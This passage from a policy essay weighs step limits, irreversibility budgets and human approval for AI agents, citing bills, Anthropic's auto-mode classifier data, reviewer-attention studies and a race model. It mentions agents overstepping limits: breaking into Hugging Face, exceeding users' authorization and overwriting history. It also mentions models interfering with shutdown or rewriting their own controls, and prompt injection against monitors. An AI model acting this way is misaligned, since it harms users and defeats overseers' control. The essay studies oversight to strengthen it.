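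The text that Lieu posted doesn't limit steps or require approval before an action. The closest it comes is a list of measures for the department to consider, including throttling the rate at which a model runs, which would slow an agent down without requiring anyone to review its work.

The bill also depends on someone noticing a problem. The department can issue an order only after it determines that a covered incident has occurred, such as interference with a shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A step limit would require human review on schedule, even if nothing seemed wrong.

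The bill would not cover most companies that run agents. It applies only to companies that offer others models trained with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those models in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this matters for the case behind the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

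The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is mainly about finding agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says that most organizations cannot tell how many unauthorized agents are running on their systems. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for listing agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access. NIST would have a year to write them, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

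Neither account mentions a step limit. However, the standards would cover tamper-proof logs, which a regulator would need in order to count steps. They would also cover detecting agents that go outside their "approved limits", and an organization could presumably set a number of steps as one of those limits.

Lawler, who sponsors controls on AI agents, presents the bill as an alternative to slowing down. He uses a version of the race objection himself, saying in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that if the United States slows down while others speed up, "We get someone else's AI."

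Ro Khanna has announced a stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes it based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. The agency would license the training and deployment of advanced models and set standards for human control. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

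The summary does not include a step limit either, although an agency with those powers might be able to write one. The ban itself limits consequential actions, because it would apply to a model that rewrote its own shutdown controls in a single step.

Other proposals also restrict kinds of action. A draft from Senator Mark Warner defines agents that deal with large online platforms for a user as "scope-limited, and revocable" and requires real-time records of what they do, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promoted in July, would require meaningful human control over lethal autonomous systems. This resembles Schulman's leash, applied to one very consequential action, the use of force. But the bill exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of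 AI weapons* (2026). Waiting for a human could make missile defence too slow to work, and civilian agents that block cyberattacks might need a similar exemption.

### The reply from people who count steps

Sahoo's budget only partly addresses Osogami's worry that harmless actions can add up to a harmful sequence. It works only if each action has a score above zero, because actions scored at zero add nothing to the total.

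In the database job, for example, the agent could swap dates of birth in hundreds of new records without using any of its budget, because writing a new record scores 0 on the grounds that staff can delete it. Staff can correct the dates from the old records, but once the agent deletes a batch of those, the errors in that batch become permanent. The harm from a deletion therefore depends on whether the earlier steps were correct, which a fixed score for deletions cannot reflect.

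A ceiling would help here, because a careful reviewer would check the new records before approving the deletion. But it would not help if no single action looked serious. The analyst agent, for example, leaks a client's holdings in a routine email after a routine database query. A reviewer who saw the whole sequence would be more likely to spot the connection than one who saw only the email.

The other reply is that someone has to choose the scores, and small changes to them can greatly change how often the agent pauses. If the 45 changes to settings scored 0 instead of 0.1, the total for the job would fall from 9.5 to 5, and the agent would pause once. If each of the 500 writes scored 0.02 instead of 0, the total would be 19.5, and it would pause five or six times. A company that wants fewer pauses has a reason to prefer low scores, and a regulator would struggle to prove that 0.02 is right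 and 0 is wrong.

An action's score also depends on circumstances. Restarting a server, for example, is more consequential if a hospital relies on it. Scoring each tool is useless for a coding agent that can run any command, because the same tool can list files or erase them. Many firms may not be ready to make these judgements. Aldridge and Krawciw found that of 75 large US money managers that disclose in regulatory filings that they use AI, only 24 report a formal policy for governing it.

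Counting steps avoids some of these judgements, but fewer than it seems to. Osogami would let regulators leave actions with a negligible effect out of the count, which amounts to scoring those actions 0 and all others 1. A plain step limit of 50 is an irreversibility budget of 50 in which every action scores 1. The two sides use the same formula but disagree about how finely to grade the actions.

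A rule could therefore combine them by giving every action a minimum score. If the 1,950 actions at 0 scored 0.01 instead, the total for the database job would be 29. With a budget of 3, the agent would pause seven to nine times, still far fewer than 39. Apparently harmless actions would also use up the budget and trigger a review after at most 300 steps. This limit would hold even if firms and regulators disagreed about the score for each kind of action, as long as the law fixed the minimum score and the budget.

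## The case against mandatory approval, and how well reviewers catch dangerous actions

Step limits and irreversibility budgets both end with a person deciding whether an agent may continue. If that person approves nearly everything, the limit only slows the agent down. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic argues that lawmakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters, rather than prescribe how they oversee it. Anthropic thinks a duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". A step limit requires less frequent review, but it still prescribes when a person must intervene, so the same objection applies.

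### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude models. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine each call separately. The other set came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and let the company follow whole sessions. A Claude model did most of the interpretation because privacy rules kept staff from reading the records.

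Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. New users broke in on about 5% of turns, and more experienced users on about 9%. (A turn here is a whole stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops, and can contain many steps.)

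Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but an interruption only shows that someone was watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic does not mention dangerous actions in any of the five common reasons it lists. Some of the increase may also come from interruptions replacing refusals, since a user who has turned off approval prompts can object only by interrupting.

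Some evidence suggests that supervising an agent can work. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as those that push visitors towards a purchase. Supervising made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

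Anthropic also found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A supporter of step limits could use the same figures to argue for a rule, because oversight appears to decrease on the long jobs that worry Osogami.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

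Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is close to the kind of law Anthropic prefers. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it from running. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it operates.

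Article 14 sets no step limit and does not generally require a person to approve each action. But for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So EU law already requires approval for at least one kind of consequential action.

Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even then, many agents will be outside the article. For example, the agent that moves customer records probably would not count as high-risk.

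Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws requiring human oversight work. Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies also give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the operator for the harm. Green has also pointed out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

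Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. This challenges Anthropic's position as well as step limits. A company can say its staff are "in a position to intervene" without ever checking whether they intervene in time.

### One dangerous command

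*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest test of approval prompts. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, an AI model that blocks any agent action it classifies as dangerous.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

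The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, or about 5%, even though human reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked.

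Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, but the drop fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Many had stopped answering prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

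### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It does not say who chose the dangerous commands, which matters because a classifier should do best on the kinds of command its makers had in mind. The testers also risked little because they were not working on their own code, and someone who knows a database is only a test copy may not mind if the agent deletes it.

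The high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated in February, a perfectly careful reviewer might also approve more than 97% of prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as wanting a different design or changing their minds.

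A fair comparison also needs the number of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The August article does not give that number for the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. At that rate, a job of 2,000 steps would have about eight wrong blocks.

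Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

The programmer Simon Willison was persuaded that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out, in a post with the same title as Anthropic's article (2026), that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

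Some independent evidence on approval is more favorable to human reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The figure rises to about two-thirds without one of the seven, a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.

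Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third contained a problem. Anthropic's testers might have seen dozens of routine commands before the dangerous one. The two results suggest that people can judge actions reasonably well when there are few of them and problems are common, but real agents mostly produce many actions with few problems among them.

Yan also tested a classifier combined with human approval. The classifier let some harmless actions through and sent 10 of the 18 actions to users, including all seven that went too far. Users approved those seven 46% of the time, so even a classifier that misses nothing may not help much if a person has the final say. Participants who could write their own rules in advance did worst. They mostly chose "ask me", and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked.

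Developers' own accounts also suggest that approval prompts get little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

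### Reviewing a whole block of work

Unlike someone approving a single command, a checkpoint reviewer is not in the middle of other work, but has much more to check.

The closest experiments to this are in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026). It reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, it could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

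In the final study, participants had about five minutes to decide whether the result of each finished job was correct, and half the results were wrong. Some jobs came with the ordinary list of steps, and others with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary list and 77% with the new display. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with either display, so the improvement came entirely from accepting more of the correct ones. The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong result. Several participants in these studies said they had trusted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

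In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

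The participants who found a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. This suggests that a useful review of even one function takes minutes. It does not prove that more time would have helped, since finding and repairing a fault itself takes time.

There is also evidence of fatigue in this kind of review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. However, the agents' code may have improved over the study's seven months, in which case approving more of it was sensible.

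| Study | What people reviewed | Problems they caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine ones | 13.6% |
| Yan | Seven excessive actions among 18 | 59.6% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished web tasks with a list of steps | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with hidden faults | 28 of 71 (39%) |

People who reviewed a finished piece of work did much better than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison and two of the samples are small. These reviewers still missed about half of the problems, in conditions that were probably easier than a normal working day.

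### What this means for a step limit

In the 2,000-step database job, a single reviewer with a limit of 10 steps would reach the fiftieth review a quarter of the way through and still have 149 to do. If attention falls after 50 reviews as it did after 50 prompts, most of the reviews would be nearly worthless. With a limit of 50 steps, the job would end before the reviewer reached the fiftieth review.

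Suppose the company gives its reviewer four hours for the whole job:

| Step limit | Reviews | Time for each review | Time for each step reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 199 | 72 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 50 | 39 | about 6 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 500 | 3 | 80 minutes | 10 seconds |

A higher limit gives the reviewer little more time per action, but it spares them from having to remind themselves 199 times what the agent was doing. It also makes each review long enough to open a few records and compare them with the originals, which is hard to do in 72 seconds.

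A clear advantage of frequent reviews is that the reviewer gets several chances to notice a repeated fault. Suppose each review has a 39% chance, the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, of catching the dates of birth that the agent starts to swap at step 301. The chance of catching the fault within three reviews is then about 77%. The third review comes after step 450 if the limit is 50 steps, but after step 1,500 if the limit is 500. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the reviews as independent, and someone who overlooks swapped dates once may well overlook them again. Using a different reviewer each time would help.

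A deletion gives no second chance, so the evidence on reviewers supports step limits for slow, repeated faults better than for sudden, irreversible ones.

Developers seem to want checkpoints tied to events. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. The option closest to a step limit was a check-in when the agent used more time or computing than expected. Among people who had interrupted an agent for that reason, 63% wanted this check-in, compared with 20% of the others.

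*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of each action as "already showing strain" and notes growing support for oversight that varies with a task's length and stakes. A step limit could be part of such oversight if it were high enough for reviewers to take each review seriously.

### Why a law might still require a person

The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers is also an AI system, and it makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded the user's authorization, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of these, it recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode cannot simply replace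 careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated this advice in August.

The classifier also does only part of a reviewer's job, because it checks only for dangerous actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results the tools return. Anthropic designed it this way so that text from the agent or a hostile web page could not lead it to approve a dangerous action. As a result, it could not compare a new customer record with the old one and detect swapped dates, as a person at a checkpoint could.

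Anthropic's Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A company could reasonably let a classifier check every action and keep its human reviewers for checkpoints and the few actions that matter most. On the evidence so far, this would probably be safer than having people approve everything.

Lawmakers may also want a person to be accountable. An employee who approves the deletion of customer records can explain the decision and lose their job over it, so they have a reason to be careful. But Green's warning applies here. If a company gives someone 199 reviews and 72 seconds for each, that person is there mainly to take the blame. It would be fairer to hold the company liable for the harm, whoever or whatever checked the action. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on liability, consumer protection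 and cyber crime can already push developers towards agents that people can oversee properly.

A regulator could also test whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than its policy states if human approvals are a formality. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals. It also recommends testing reviewers with faulty proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise suggests planting known errors in an agent's output.

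For example, a firm that carried out 2,000 reviews a year could plant one error in each of 100 reviews. If its reviewers caught only 14, the regulator would know that the checkpoints were not working, even if the paperwork was complete. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only one of 11 when a task without faults came in between.

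## The race objection, and the reply that one rule can bind everyone

According to the race objection, a limit on steps fails even if alert reviewers catch most faults, because the firms and countries that follow it lose to those that don't. Under a limit of 50 steps, the agent that moves customer records stops 39 times, while a rival's agent need not stop at all.

The objection is strongest for agents that help build other AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

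Delays in this kind of work compound. Suppose two labs start with equally capable models. The first doubles its models' capability every six months, while the second takes seven and a half months because of human reviews. After three years, the first lab's models are 64 times as capable as when it started, and the second's are about 28 times as capable. A 25% delay in each doubling has left the second lab with less than half the first's capability. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure capability so precisely, but they show why a lab might fear a delay that looks small.

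### A firm that limits itself

The objection is hardest to answer when one firm adopts a limit voluntarily. The firm's customers wait longer and probably pay more, and its rivals' agents keep running without review, so the public is hardly any safer.

Schulman expects competitive pressure to build against his step limit. The pressure would grow as agents got faster, because each review would delay more steps. A five-minute review delays 60 steps if each step takes five seconds, and 600 if each takes half a second.

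Many employees of the leading companies agree that no firm can slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Those commitments concerned training and releasing models, but the same reasoning would apply to a voluntary step limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company would still stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI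 safely.

Amodei also thinks competition can reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A voluntary step limit might similarly attract customers, such as banks that want proof that someone reviews an agent's work. But Amodei's evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he concedes that staying in the lead, where the effect is strongest, also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor bargain because Anthropic pulls other companies into both races and its standards are still "woefully inadequate".

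The commenter who called Worley's ban on closed-loop AI a "non-starter" objected to the lost capability. That loss would be a drawback even if there were only one developer, so making everyone follow the same rule does not address the objection.

### A country that limits its own firms

A national law removes the problem between domestic firms, because they all have to stop at step 50, but the objection still applies to foreign rivals. Lawler raised this version when he warned that the United States would get "someone else's AI" if it slowed down. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap.

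How much of an advantage foreign rivals gain depends on which agents the law covers. If it covers every agent used on American customers' records, a foreign supplier bidding for the database job needs the same 39 reviews as an American one, and has an advantage only in other markets. Similarly, a carmaker from a country with loose safety rules has to meet American standards to sell cars in America.

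Applying the step limit to every model sold in the United States doesn't help with agents that work inside AI labs. American law wouldn't stop a foreign lab from letting its agents run for thousands of steps on the design of its next model. The lab could then sell the improved model in the United States, where customers would run it under the step limit.

A legislator could exempt AI research from the limit, which would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. But this work worries Amodei most, because he thinks self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The exemption would make the law easier to pass by leaving out some of the agents for which a limit is most justified.

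### Countries that race each other

Some people fear losing political power more than losing customers. In a scenario for 2028, Anthropic imagines Chinese firms catching up with American ones or even overtaking them. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules for AI and use the best models for "automated repression at scale". Amodei likewise opposes a general pause partly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

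In Anthropic's scenario, however, China catches up because American policymakers fail to close loopholes that give it access to computing power. Someone who shares this fear could therefore support both a step limit at home and tighter controls on chips.

According to Axios, Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. If every government reasons this way, each will use the others as an excuse for setting no limit.

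Schulman and Lawler were discussing controls on agents. Most of the other people quoted here were discussing how fast companies develop new models, so their arguments apply to a step limit only to the extent that it would slow that development.

### How a fine changes the choice

Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by ignoring a rule, even though both would do better if both followed it. The table gives an example with two firms, A and B. The numbers show how well each firm does, with A's result first.

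| | B complies | B ignores the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ignores the limit | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by ignoring the limit. If B ignores the limit, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by ignoring it. A gains one unit by ignoring the limit in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both ignore the limit and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied.

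A promise to comply does not help, because each firm gains by breaking it. A fine does. Let p be the chance that a regulator detects a violation and F the fine, measured in the same units. Breaking the rule then costs pF on average, so complying pays if

pF > 1

If one unit is worth $100 million and the regulator detects one violation in five, the fine has to be more than $500 million to deter a violation. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum for most violations is $2 million a day, so a fine would take 250 days to reach $500 million. If the regulator detected one violation in two, the fine would only have to be more than $200 million, so better detection can substitute for a much larger fine.

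A firm that complies under such a law can expect its domestic rivals to comply for the same reason. Both firms move from 2 to 3, so complying is not a sacrifice for the public. The basic reply to the race objection is that competitive pressure, which makes it foolish for one firm to limit itself, is a reason to limit all of them.

Now suppose B is abroad, where the fine doesn't apply. A complies and gets 1, while B ignores the limit and gets 4. Without the law each would have had 2, so A loses one unit and B gains two. A fine that covers only half of the competitors can therefore leave the half that complies worse off than if there were no fine.

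### A model of racing with fewer precautions

The table has only two choices, but firms can reduce safety precautions by varying amounts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much they would reduce them if the first team to build a very powerful AI won everything.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

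A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Skimping on safety can decide the race if μ is small. If μ is large, it rarely changes who wins because the teams usually differ so much in capability.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, so this costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

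s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams would both take full precautions. Five teams would each choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less reason to protect the value of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, these produce the following chances of disaster:

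| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, but can raise it when each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

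The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows can tell when cutting corners is worthwhile. If every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut enough corners to discourage the team behind it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead takes no risk.

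The harmful information in this model is about capability. Firms still need to know whether their rivals are complying if they are to trust each other. A regulator could use logs and inspections to check compliance, publish which firms comply, and keep the performance of each firm's agents confidential.

The model also strongly supports a common rule. In all three cases, the most capable team wins. It would also have won if every team had taken full precautions, since that would have reduced every score by the same amount. The race therefore adds danger without changing the winner, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, merge into joint projects or agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately.

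However, a step limit would hurt a company whose agents work in runs of 2,000 steps more than one whose agents rarely take 20, so it could change who wins. The assumption that the winner takes everything is also wrong for most businesses. A firm that comes second in moving customer databases can still make a good profit. The model fits the leading labs better, if a small lead in AI research compounds.

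### When assurance is enough

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that AI developers have to race. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, she compares them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everybody, including themselves, so walking can be in a person's own interest even if someone else is running.

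If Grace is right, one of the numbers in the two-firm table is wrong. If both firms ignore the limit and the result is a catastrophe, each gets 0 instead of 2. A firm that expects its rival to ignore the limit then does better by complying, which gets it 1 instead of 0. It would still prefer to be the only one to ignore the limit, so Grace's point weakens the race objection without removing it. Grace also recognizes that part of the problem is that people can persuade themselves they will sprint more carefully than the next person.

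In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that firms are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other to do so, gain more when everyone cooperates, lose less when they cooperate alone, gain less by exploiting others' caution, and lose more when nobody cooperates.

Two of these changes are enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a much easier problem. Suppose each firm gets 4 instead of 3 when both comply, because customers trust agents more and buy more of them. Suppose also that if only one firm ignores the limit, it gets 3 instead of 4, because some customers avoid it.

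| | B complies | B ignores the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complies | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A ignores the limit | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm now prefers to comply if the other does, and to ignore the limit if the other ignores it. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will comply. Complying is worth 4q + (1 − q) to A on average, and ignoring the limit is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so complying is better when q is more than one half. Inspections or shared logs could make each firm confident enough in the other to comply without the threat of a fine.

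The more rivals a firm has, the less confident it can be that all of them will comply. Suppose one violator is enough to make the arrangement fail, and each rival is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others. A firm with one rival can be 90% sure that its rival will comply, but a firm with seven can be only 48% sure that all of them will, and it does better to ignore the limit.

The right table probably depends on the kind of harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress responded with bills that would cover other developers too. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A firm therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to prevent such disasters. But if a rival's agent swaps the day and the month in its customers' dates of birth, the harm falls on that rival and its customers, and other firms may gain business.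 Assurance that rivals will comply might be enough for rules about catastrophes, while limits meant to prevent ordinary mistakes would more likely need penalties.

### The call to pace the whole frontier

People at the leading AI companies now accept much of the race objection. They agree that no company can slow down alone, but they conclude that governments should help all the companies slow down together.

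The July letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It requests the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Schulman signed it, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

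The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety went further in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to work together and called coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms" that can prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published a plan on 12 September. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements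 with authoritarian ones.

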